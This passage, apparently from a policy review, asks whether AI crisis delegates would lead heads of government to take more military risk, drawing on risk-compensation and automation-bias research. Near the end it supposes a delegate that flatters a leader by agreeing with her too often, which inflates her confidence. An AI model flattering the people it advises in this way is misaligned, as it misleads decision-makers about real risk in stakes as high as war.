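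Governments may automate out of fear rather than confidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the main factor is how confident a state is in its second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure of its second strike has little need for risky automation, but one that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first hour might accept an unreliable system because the alternative looks worse. The article suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan could therefore be more tempted than the United States, though it leaves this prediction to be tested by future evidence.

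A leader who automates for this reason may fully understand the system's faults. But the article adds that in the early, overconfident stage of the technology's life cycle, militaries may think AI surveillance gives them an advantage and take more chances in a crisis. This is close to the third link of the four-link argument, though the article offers it as a possibility and does not test it.

### Where the danger comes from

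How much an AI delegate can help depends on what makes a crisis dangerous. Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling left too little room for human choice, because even if a nuclear weapon goes off by accident, nuclear war follows only if someone decides to respond. They trace the danger to accidents, leaders who panic or misread events, and people a leader cannot control, including the adversary and any officers with authority to launch.

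A delegate might reduce some of these dangers but not others. Suppose that, of the 0.5 per cent danger in each step, 0.2 points come from accidents among the prime minister's own ships and 0.3 from what the neighbour might do. A delegate that prevents every accident on her side still leaves a danger of 0.3 per cent. But she sees only that her fleet never has accidents, and she may conclude that she controls the whole crisis. Pauly and McDermott cite research on this "illusion of control", which finds that people at the top of hierarchies tend to overestimate their control over events. They also cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that leaders tend to see an adversary as more unified than it is. A prime minister who did this might mistake one nervous captain's shot for an order from the enemy capital, and her own fleet's perfect discipline would make that mistake easier to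 make.

Pauly and McDermott also think that nuclear threats work partly because nobody can be sure what a frightened or humiliated leader will do. If so, visibly handing a crisis to a calm and predictable delegate would weaken a leader's threats. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to strengthen such threats. Both views can be right, because a system that reliably backs away removes the adversary's fear, while one that reliably launches increases it. The adversary's beliefs about the program matter more than whether a machine or a person is in charge.

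In *Brinkmanship*, Reiter (2025) doubts that leaders play this game at all. He argues that states try to decide for themselves whether to go to war and avoid creating risks they cannot control. He finds that inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945, and that in the few cases where it did, no state had deliberately created the risk to make a commitment more believable. He interprets the crises over Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Cuba as cases where leaders were willing and able to control the danger.

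The rarity of such wars is weaker evidence than it looks. The CSIS article observes that we might be unable to tell from history whether the annual chance of nuclear war is 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Even at a constant 2 per cent a year, the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war would be about one in five. Reiter's evidence about how leaders behaved in particular crises does not depend on this calculation, and it is a serious objection to any model in which leaders deliberately raise the risk of disaster.

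This argument is less of an objection to the worry about AI delegates. If Reiter is right, few leaders would want a machine that launches by itself, but many would want one that seems to offer control. A leader who gambles deliberately knows she is taking a risk and can limit it. A leader who confronts an adversary only when she thinks she can control the outcome has no such limit in mind, so she depends much more on judging her delegate correctly.

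## Field and laboratory studies of risk compensation

Researchers have spent fifty years studying whether people "use up" the extra safety of mandatory seat belts, helmets and better brakes, in Hedlund's (2000) phrase, by taking more risks. No one has run an experiment that gives AI delegates to some heads of government and not others, then compares how many confrontations each group starts. But the safety research bears on the last two links of the argument: whether people who see less danger take more risk, and whether they take so much more that they end up worse off.

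### Seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Peltzman examined trends in road deaths alongside economic and other variables, and claimed that drivers had offset virtually the whole benefit. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman thought that extra deaths among people outside cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them, which would be full compensation.

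Later tests mostly found a smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the protection from the devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Winston (2016) notes that most tests have found some compensation, but that nearly all used totals for a country, state, county or city. Careless driving by people wearing seat belts is only one possible cause of a rise in a state's pedestrian deaths.

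In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) tested whether seat belts make drivers careless. American states passed seat-belt laws at different times from December 1984 onwards, so they could compare states with and without a law in the same year. They separated deaths among car occupants, about 35,000 a year, from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, about 5,000 a year. A driver's belt cannot protect the second group, so if belts make drivers careless, more people in that group should die where more drivers wear belts.

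People are more likely to buckle up when the roads are dangerous, which can make seat belts look as if they cause deaths. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by looking only at changes in belt use that resulted from seat belt laws. They think earlier researchers who ignored it found risk compensation that wasn't there. A historian of AI delegates could make the same mistake by simply counting wars with and without them. If leaders turn to their delegates mainly in the worst crises, that count would make the delegates look more dangerous than they are.

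Using data from 1983 to 1997, Cohen and Einav found that seat belts reduced deaths among occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among anyone else. They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the government expected 5,536. Compensation could explain some of the gap, because their test would miss careless driving that harms only people in the car, such as hitting a tree. Cautious drivers may also be the first to obey a new law, and they have fewer crashes in which a belt could save them.

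*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) replicated these results and added data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. Most of its estimates for people outside cars show no effect, but a few show more deaths, mainly when they give populous states more weight and look at states that tightened an existing law. Any compensation is therefore too small to appear consistently in 37 years of data.

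Individual drivers may still take more risks when they wear a seat belt. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* describes an experiment on Dutch roads in which drivers new to wearing belts went faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. The article adds that such behaviour does not cancel the benefit of protection. The compensation is partial, as it was among the Paris pedestrians who came a little closer to people in masks.

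### Brakes and racing cars

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. This changes how the car handles, so drivers can learn what the brakes do and rely on them. A seat belt, by contrast, has no noticeable effect until a crash.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports a trial in Munich in which researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, since reckless or cautious drivers might otherwise have chosen the better brakes. The researchers were testing risk homeostasis theory, which predicts that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run because they do not change how much risk a driver will accept. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. By later accounts, the cabs with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than the others, which would mean that drivers compensated fully, or almost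 fully, for the better brakes.

The researchers also studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986, and identified six ways the drivers compensated. One was to pay less attention because they felt safer. Another was to overestimate how safe they were in certain conditions, which is close to overconfidence in a delegate. A leader could also pay less attention without sending any extra ships, for instance by skipping briefings or waiting a day longer to telephone the other capital.

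This result does not prove risk homeostasis. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, reports the researcher Rune Elvik's objection that supporters can make the theory fit any result, which means no result supports it. They can say that drivers kept to their target level of risk if accidents stay level, and that the target changed if accidents fall.

Evidence from the United States is less clear. According to the road-safety agency NHTSA, several studies of crash data suggested that cars with four-wheel anti-lock brakes had more single-vehicle crashes, which almost cancelled out the brakes' benefits. Some researchers suspected that drivers were going faster. NHTSA then lent six instrumented cars to drivers for two months at a time, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without, and found no significant difference in how they drove. Six cars may be too few to detect a small change. But a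 safety measure can also fall short without leading people to take more risks. For example, anti-lock brakes let a driver steer during an emergency stop, so a panicked driver may steer off the road.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Drivers reacted more strongly to changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened. This fits the earlier model, in which a leader who expects any war to be small has more reason to risk one. Racing drivers have an unusually strong motive to take risks, since the fastest driver wins.

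### Helmets

Research on helmets has produced conflicting results. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, asked people to wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks on a laboratory task, even though the helmet gave them no protection in the task and they thought it was only there to hold the eye tracker. If this result applied to leaders, having an AI delegate for naval crises might make a prime minister bolder in a trade dispute.

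Studies of actual cycling give little support to the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks. Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues had people cycle a test route with and without a helmet, gave them up to two hours to get used to the helmet, and then repeated the test. Getting used to the helmet did not make them ride faster, and the researchers concluded that risk compensation was unlikely. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (2023), a review of meta-analyses, found no clear evidence that helmets cause riskier cycling and concluded that the fall in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any such effect.

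Some studies find the opposite of compensation. In Taiwan between 2011 and 2016, motorcyclists without helmets were more likely to ride drunk or without a licence, according to *Unhelmeted Riding, Drunk Riding, and Unlicensed Riding among Motorcyclists*. This is weak evidence about how a helmet changes a rider's behaviour, because careful people may be more likely to wear one. Comparing leaders who choose AI delegates with leaders who don't would have the same problem.

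Protection may also change how people are trained, as in American football. The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* suggests that the first helmets may have increased fatal injuries because players learned to make contact with their heads. ISHN notes that players in full equipment take more risks but suffer far fewer injuries than they would without it. Both could be true, since a helmet can protect a player in a collision while encouraging coaches to teach a more dangerous game. Similarly, a navy might plan patrols that only make sense if its AI delegate works, and a cautious prime minister could then inherit risks she would never have chosen.

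### Driver assistance and a talking robot

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead. It resembles an AI delegate more closely than a helmet does, because it takes over part of the driver's job. A driver who trusts it might go faster or watch the road less. Research on how drivers respond to safety systems has produced mixed results, according to *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023), a study of police records in Israel. So there is no settled figure for how much less careful driving offsets the safety benefit of driver assistance.

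Giving drivers information may not change their behavior much either. In a driving-simulator study, *Information, assessment, or decision* (2025), feedback alone had only a limited effect on how fast people drove and how closely they followed the car ahead. The researchers concluded that risky driving came more from motivation than from ability, and that drivers too often considered the risks acceptable.

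*The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2021) is the nearest laboratory analogue to an adviser who emboldens a leader. In the study, 180 psychology students each inflated 30 balloons on a computer screen. Each pump added a penny to a temporary bank, which the student could collect at any time but lost if the balloon burst. The chance of bursting was 1 in 128 on the first pump, 1 in 127 on the second, and so on. One group worked alone, and another worked beside a 1.2-metre-tall robot that gave instructions and then stayed silent. In a third group, the robot urged students on whenever they stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon, with questions such as "Why did you stop pumping?"

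The median student in the encouraged group pumped 1.23 times as often as the median student working alone and burst 1.38 times as many balloons. The silent robot made almost no difference. Hanoch and colleagues' test probably overstates the certainty of the difference in pumps, because it appears to treat each pump as separate evidence even though one bold student could make hundreds. But the encouraged group also earned on average 1.20 times as much money as those working alone, a difference that was significant on a more standard test.

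Students working alone typically pumped about 19% less after a balloon burst, while encouraged students showed no significant change. This may be the most worrying result for leaders, because it suggests that an adviser can weaken a person's response to a bad outcome. However, students with the silent robot didn't cut back significantly either, so encouragement may not be the whole explanation.

The robot's advice was good. Someone who plans to stop after n pumps can expect to earn n(128 − n)/128 pence, which is highest at 64 pumps, so pushing a timid student towards 50 raised her expected earnings. If a burst also carried a fine of 64 pence, expected earnings would be n(64 − n)/128 pence, and the best place to stop would be 32. A student who followed the robot to 50 would then expect about 5.5 pence instead of 8. Encouragement that helps when failure does little damage can therefore do harm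 when the damage is severe, as it would be if a failure led to war.

The robot did not make the balloons stronger or claim to, so the experiment shows that encouragement can increase risk-taking, but not that trust in protection does. No person encouraged the students, so the experiment also cannot show whether a machine is more persuasive than a person. Most participants were young women playing for pennies. A better test of the argument would vary how much protection people have, as Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) did with construction workers who laid shingles on a real sloping roof while a virtual scene made it seem 20 feet high. They tracked the workers' movements and physical responses under three levels of protection, and they warn that protective measures can create a false sense of security.

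### When people are likely to compensate

Hedlund proposed four conditions that help explain these mixed results. As Masliah lists them, people are unlikely to adapt to a safety measure if they don't notice it, if it doesn't affect them physically or mentally, if they have no motive to change, or if someone tightly controls their behaviour. When none of these applies, people may compensate, but they don't always. Many drivers notice their belts, feel safer in them, want to arrive sooner and can drive a little faster, yet seat-belt laws still save lives.

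A leader would almost certainly notice a delegate that she talks to every day, but she might not notice a particular safeguard inside it, such as a rule that it must check two sensors before reporting an attack. Engineers could improve such safeguards without tempting her to take more risk.

An AI delegate affects a leader mentally if it changes how a crisis feels to her. If it turns forty alarming messages into one calm page, she may feel safer even if the chance of war is the same. A delegate that often warned her of disaster would make her feel less safe.

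Whether a leader has a motive to take more risk when an action becomes safer depends on her goal. The prime minister with three frigates wants the disputed waters, so she can use the extra safety to press her claim, much as a racing driver can use it to go faster. A leader who sends a ship only to rescue stranded sailors is more like a commuter, and has no reason to send a second ship because the trip has become safer.

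Freedom to act varies a lot between governments. A prime minister who needs her cabinet's consent may be unable to use the extra safety, while a president who can order ships to sea alone may use all of it. CSIS's article on nuclear risk compensation argues that state leaders usually have many ways to compensate, because international institutions are too weak to stop them. Together, the four conditions suggest that an ambitious leader with few limits on her power would compensate more than an ordinary driver does, but they don't show how much more.

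### Where leaders differ from drivers

Drivers get frequent feedback. A driver who follows too closely will often have to brake hard, and may slow down long before he crashes. Leaders face few serious crises, so they have few chances to find out that they have overrated a delegate.

The prime minister's delegate has handled a dozen incidents without a shot being fired. Suppose each incident was as dangerous as the frigate mission. The chance of twelve quiet incidents would be 89 per cent if the risk of war was 1 per cent each time, as she believes, and 61 per cent if it was 4 per cent. Her record is only about 1.4 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. A hundred quiet incidents would be about 22 times as likely, but few leaders stay in office long enough to see a hundred crises. The real incidents were smaller than the frigate mission, so they are even weaker evidence that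 she is right.

A leader also faces an opponent who can adapt. A neighbouring government might push harder if it thought the prime minister's delegate would always turn her ships away, whereas a cyclist doesn't ride closer to a car because its driver is wearing a seat belt. Cohen and Einav's finding may therefore deserve less weight in a crisis, since the danger from other people in their data did not depend on anyone trying to exploit a driver's safety. In Nalebuff's model of brinkmanship, the two sides' reactions may cancel a safety gain altogether.

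Nuclear security is closer to the leader's situation. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons: one fault can defeat several safeguards together (common-mode error), each guard may leave the work to the others (social shirking), and people may take more risk because they trust the extra protection (overcompensation).

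All three could affect a leader who keeps her human staff and adds an AI delegate. Suppose her staff miss one dangerous error in ten. If the delegate is equally good and fails independently, together they will miss one in a hundred. But they may rely on the same faulty intelligence, and the staff may relax because the delegate is watching, so that together they miss one in twenty. That is still half the rate of the staff alone, but if the leader assumes they miss one in a hundred and runs four times as many missions, she will have twice as many missed errors as before.

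Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a simple security system supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs at real sites. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replies that Sagan's arguments show a need to think carefully about the number of guards, but do not show that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit, and he adds that Sagan acknowledges this. Likewise, when an AI delegate works alongside human staff, the possibility of overcompensation is a reason to check how the leader behaves, but not enough to reject the delegate.

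Sagan raised a related worry about states in *More Will Be Worse*. He thought the United States might help new nuclear states prevent accidents and unauthorised use, for instance by sharing safer weapon designs. But he warned that a broad policy of making their weapons safer could backfire because of what it might lead those states to believe, so he favoured sharing technology that improved safety without making the weapons readier for use. By the same reasoning, a leader should be less tempted to take risks with a delegate that only detects false alarms than with one that also helps her manoeuvre her fleet.

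The Latecomer goes further and says that risk, like energy, tends to be conserved. Evidence from seat belts and helmets contradicts this as a general rule. CSIS's article is more hopeful and describes conditions besides secrecy in which leaders compensate only weakly. One is that even well-informed leaders may miss evidence they don't want to see, though a leader who wants a confrontation is more likely to overlook a delegate's faults than its benefits.

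Another condition is that a measure reduces harm to people the leader doesn't take into account, so it doesn't change her incentives. If the prime minister ignores the danger to foreign fishing crews, a delegate that steers her frigates away from them will save lives without making her bolder. According to the article, this can fail in war. Weapons that kill fewer civilians may make leaders more willing to attack, because even those who don't care about foreign civilians may fear economic damage and international pressure.

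Compensation is also weak when leaders have no opportunity to take more risk. According to the article, removing that opportunity is easier further down the chain of command, for example by securing nuclear weapons against officers who might use them without permission. An AI delegate that prevented such use would make it harder for one officer to start a war, but the prime minister could still deploy her frigates.

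Some governments already seem to expect their rivals to compensate. According to CSIS's article, China has opposed certain measures to reduce the risk of conflict because it sees them as guardrails that make provocative behaviour safer. A rival who sees an AI delegate the same way may start preparing for bolder moves by its owner as soon as he learns of it, even if she has not changed her plans.

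## Experiments on how people in security roles take machine advice

A leader will offset the safety a delegate provides by taking more risks only if she trusts the delegate. Several research groups have measured this trust by giving people a military task, recording their answers, and letting them change those answers after receiving a machine's advice. The participants were ordinary adults, students and cadets rather than heads of government, and most tasks involved recognising a target.

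### Friend or enemy aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

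Ten test rounds followed. In each, the participant had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and identify it as friendly or enemy. An adviser then gave its own answer, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomly chose whether the adviser's answer was right. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer was final.

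People with the least background in AI, a measure combining knowledge, familiarity and experience of using it, changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. It peaked close to the average background score, which was only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. A prime minister who has attended a few briefings on AI and used a chatbot may be near the peak.

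These rates understate how often people switched when they disagreed with the verdict, because about half of the verdicts must have matched the participant's first answer, leaving no reason to switch. If almost nobody switched after agreement, a rate of 25 per cent means that people switched in about half of all disagreements.

Half of the advice was right, though, so switching was not always over-reliance. Someone who dropped a wrong answer for a right one had used the adviser well. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that went from wrong to right rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70. The top of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 participants correctly answered both questions that tested their knowledge of AI. The experiment is stronger evidence that a little knowledge makes people more willing to follow a machine than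 that expertise removes this tendency.

The argument about leaders depends on how AI advisers compare with human staff. People switched most often on a human's advice when the adviser was well tested, but switched more often on an AI's advice when the adviser was still in testing. A leader might therefore trust an unproven delegate more than a new recruit, without trusting a proven delegate more than her experienced advisers.

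### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who had attended university and were no older than 25.

The test for automation bias used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The two groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public.

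These percentages seem to understate how often wrong AI advice misled people. The cadets' 3.9 per cent is 20 trials out of 516, which is roughly the number of easy trials in which 236 cadets would have received any AI advice, right or wrong. The total therefore seems to include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model to only the trials with wrong advice, and it predicts that cadets follow such advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. Both rates are about double the headline figures, though cadets are still misled about half as often as the public.

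The figures for rejecting correct advice have a similar problem. Cadets were counted as rejecting it in 44.4 per cent of all trials. If about half of the advice was correct, they failed to switch in almost nine out of ten trials with correct advice. In many of those trials they had probably already given the answer the machine recommended, since they identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer. The near-identical rates for cadets and civilians are therefore poor evidence that the two groups are equally averse to algorithms.

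It is unclear why the cadets were harder to mislead. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and high-stakes decisions may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task, but once the model controlled for group membership, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The difference might come from military training in general, the kind of person West Point admits, or the kind of cadet who answers a survey from the course director.

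Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Neither group responded significantly differently to AI and human advisers. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' attention to testing as a sign of calibrated trust. It was a sensible response to what the cadets knew, although the well-tested adviser in this experiment was wrong just as often as the other one.

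The comparison has other weaknesses. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots became common, while the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but people's willingness to believe an algorithm may have changed in those three years. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets came from an American academy. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

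Participants saw only a short verdict from an unnamed algorithm, although Defense One calls the adviser a chatbot. Unlike a delegate built on a language model, the algorithm could not explain the verdict, answer questions or counter objections.

The experiment also could not detect people's failures to act when a machine doesn't prompt them, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Such failures may matter more in a crisis than following a bad recommendation. For example, if a delegate doesn't mention a submarine near the frigates, the prime minister has no advice about it to question.

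### Deciding whether to kill on random advice

The cadets could check the easier aircraft for themselves, but participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had no way to check their answers. They played the operators of an armed drone, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight pictures of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

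The first experiment had 135 participants from a university. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification of the target 58.3 per cent of the time and their decision about whether to kill 61.9 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, which had 423 online participants, the figures were 67.3 and 66.7 per cent.

The robot's advice made people much less accurate. In the first experiment, participants' initial answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. This can happen when people whose first answers are mostly right always give way to random disagreement, because most of the answers they change were correct.

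Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should give way only to an adviser who is right more often, and the participants had no evidence that the robot was. It had told them that it could make mistakes, and they never learned whether its earlier answers were correct. Participants in the second experiment nevertheless rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. In both experiments, people who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to give way.

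The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the second experiment, people reversed their identifications 67.9 per cent of the time with a talkative humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text. A leader would probably not be much safer with a delegate that used a plain text display.

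These reversal rates are far higher than the cadets' 8.3 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the cadets' figure includes cases in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. Holbrook and colleagues also did not recruit soldiers. But the chance to check the answer probably matters a great deal. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, where the aircraft's features were more obscured. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people who changed their answers had been less sure of their first answers than people who kept theirs.

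A prime minister judging whether a neighbouring state is bluffing has no guide to consult and may not know the answer until she has committed her forces. Her position is closer to that of the drone operators than to that of the cadets. Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their results do not show whether she would defer more to a machine than to a general. A human adviser who disagreed just as firmly might have changed as many minds.

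### Why reliable systems get less scrutiny

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera reported that people over-rely more on automation that is consistently accurate, which suggests that engineers can't solve over-reliance just by building better systems.

People probably check a reliable machine less over time because checking takes effort and rarely finds a mistake. Someone who checks a hundred answers and finds one mistake has spent most of that effort confirming correct answers. She starts checking less, and then misses a mistake when it comes. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot himself shortly before the first fatal American crash involving the system. According to Kahn and colleagues in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, he became so comfortable that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

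Accidents can fall even as automation bias rises, if the system makes fewer mistakes. Suppose one system makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases and its user catches 8, so 2 get through. A better system makes only 1 mistake in 100 cases, which its user misses. The second user is more biased but safer, as long as she doesn't take on much riskier work because of the system's record.

Lyell and Coiera compared steady accuracy with accuracy that went up and down, so the variation itself may keep users alert. If so, a mediocre but consistent delegate could also make its users complacent. A delegate that handles routine incidents perfectly and fails only in rare, large crises would be a particular problem, because its users would get no practice at catching its mistakes before a major crisis.

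People can also transfer their trust from one automated system to another. Kahn and colleagues describe research in which drivers who first used a more capable system extended their trust to others that might be less capable. A leader whose software sorts satellite pictures well might similarly expect too much of software that negotiates, even though success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

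### What officers say about trust

Senior officers are closer to a leader's circle than cadets are. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will draw its future generals and admirals from this group.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which combines features at random to measure how much each one affects people's answers. He asked the officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an adversary of similar strength. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, which varied in nine features, including purpose, precision, degree of human control and number of civilian deaths.

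Officers' trust was measured on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). It averaged 0.70 for the most precise versions of the technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Versions in which humans kept some control averaged 0.68, compared with 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when deaths were highest. Officers also trusted the technology more when it was subject to international or American regulation, but their trust did not depend on whether an adversary had it too.

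Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, concluded from what appears to be the same survey that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, however good it was. But the averages suggest milder doubts. If 0.5 marks the point between trust and distrust, the officers leaned towards trust even when the technology was fully autonomous.

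The survey is good evidence that officers don't trust AI indiscriminately. However, they rated each technology knowing how many civilians it would kill and how much it would help the mission. A leader has to decide how far to rely on a delegate before she knows the consequences. The officers were also judging a battlefield technology rather than advice to a head of government, although Lushenko argues that their attitudes probably carry over.

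*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in ethical military decisions, found that participants often doubted that the robot understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths. These accounts suggest that participants did not simply defer to the robot, but people do not always know what changed their minds, so what they say about machines may differ from how they use them.

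Perhaps people trust machines more on factual questions than on moral ones. That would explain why the drone operators so often deferred to the machine about what they had seen, while participants in the field study resisted advice about what was right. A decision to risk war involves both kinds of question. A prime minister could insist on making the moral choice herself and still send out her ships because she accepts her delegate's estimate that the danger is only one in a hundred.

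An organisation can also determine how much its members trust a machine. In 2003, failures in the American Patriot air-defence missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automatic settings. The US Navy gave operators of its Aegis system a larger role, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* treats as a bias towards the human. A survey of individuals would miss this difference between organisations. If a government's crisis procedures required everyone to start from the delegate's assessment, even sceptical officials might rarely challenge it.

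### Agreement and self-confidence

A delegate can make a leader bolder just by agreeing with her. Holbrook and colleagues asked participants how confident they were before and after they heard from the robot. When the robot agreed and participants kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale in both experiments. The agreement was random, so it gave them no reason to be more confident.

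When the robot disagreed and participants held firm, their confidence fell by only 8 to 9 points. This does not prove that agreement has a stronger effect than disagreement, because the people who held firm had been more confident to begin with, and most of the others had switched. But it does suggest that a self-assured leader might be harder to sway when a delegate warned her and still gain confidence when it agreed. Horowitz and Kahn's results fit the first part of this pattern. People who got every practice picture right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

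Holbrook and colleagues' robot disagreed half the time. An adviser that tried to please would agree more often, so its agreement would be weaker evidence that the leader was right. Suppose a leader is 70 per cent sure that her neighbour will back down. Her delegate agrees with her 95 per cent of the time when she is right and 80 per cent of the time when she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, its agreement should raise her confidence only to about 73 per cent. If she mistakes it for a frank adviser that would agree only 20 per cent of the time when she is wrong, she will become 92 per cent sure.

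In this example, the leader overrates her delegate's candour and so overrates her own judgement. To correct the error fully, she would need to know both how accurate the delegate's forecasts are and how often it agrees with leaders who turn out to be wrong. Flattering human advisers cause the same problem, so a delegate makes it worse only if it flatters her more than they do or if she is slower to notice its flattery.

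Because every participant worked with a robot, Holbrook and colleagues could not test whether regular use of AI makes people overrate themselves even when the AI doesn't flatter them.

### From trust to confrontation

All of this evidence concerns whether people trust a machine's advice. The drone experiments come closest to a decision about force, but the participants faced no adversary who could respond and had no reason to want a confrontation. They were also less willing to defer to the machine when they had first identified a target as civilian, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. Experiments in which people choose whether to use force match the prime minister's problem more closely.

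How much a leader must trust her delegate before it changes her decision depends on how much risk she already accepts. In the frigate example, her staff put the chance of war at 5 per cent and her delegate puts it at 1 per cent. If she gives the delegate's estimate a weight of w and her staff's a weight of 1 − w, she puts the chance at 5 − 4w per cent. She will send the ships only if this is 2 per cent or less, so w must be at least 0.75. At a weight of 0.6, she trusts the delegate more than her staff but still keeps the ships in port. A leader willing to accept a 4 per cent risk would need a weight of only 0.25.

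## Experiments and wargames on the decision to use force

In a 2006 wargame experiment, Dominic Johnson and colleagues found that players who expected to do unusually well were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks. This links inflated expectations to the use of force, which the studies of trust in advice could not do. But the researchers did not set the players' expectations. An aggressive person may both expect to win and want to attack, so the result does not show that raising someone's confidence would make them more likely to attack.

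The players also overrated their own chances of success. A leader who trusts an AI delegate too much to contain a crisis is overconfident about avoiding a war rather than winning one. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011), which presents a computer model of overconfidence in war, cites research showing that most people exaggerate their abilities, their control over events and their invulnerability to risk. Overconfidence in a delegate most resembles the exaggerated sense of control. The article also notes that these biases seem stronger in groups and states than in individuals. If so, a cabinet might not correct its leader's mistake.

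### Do drones lead to more force?

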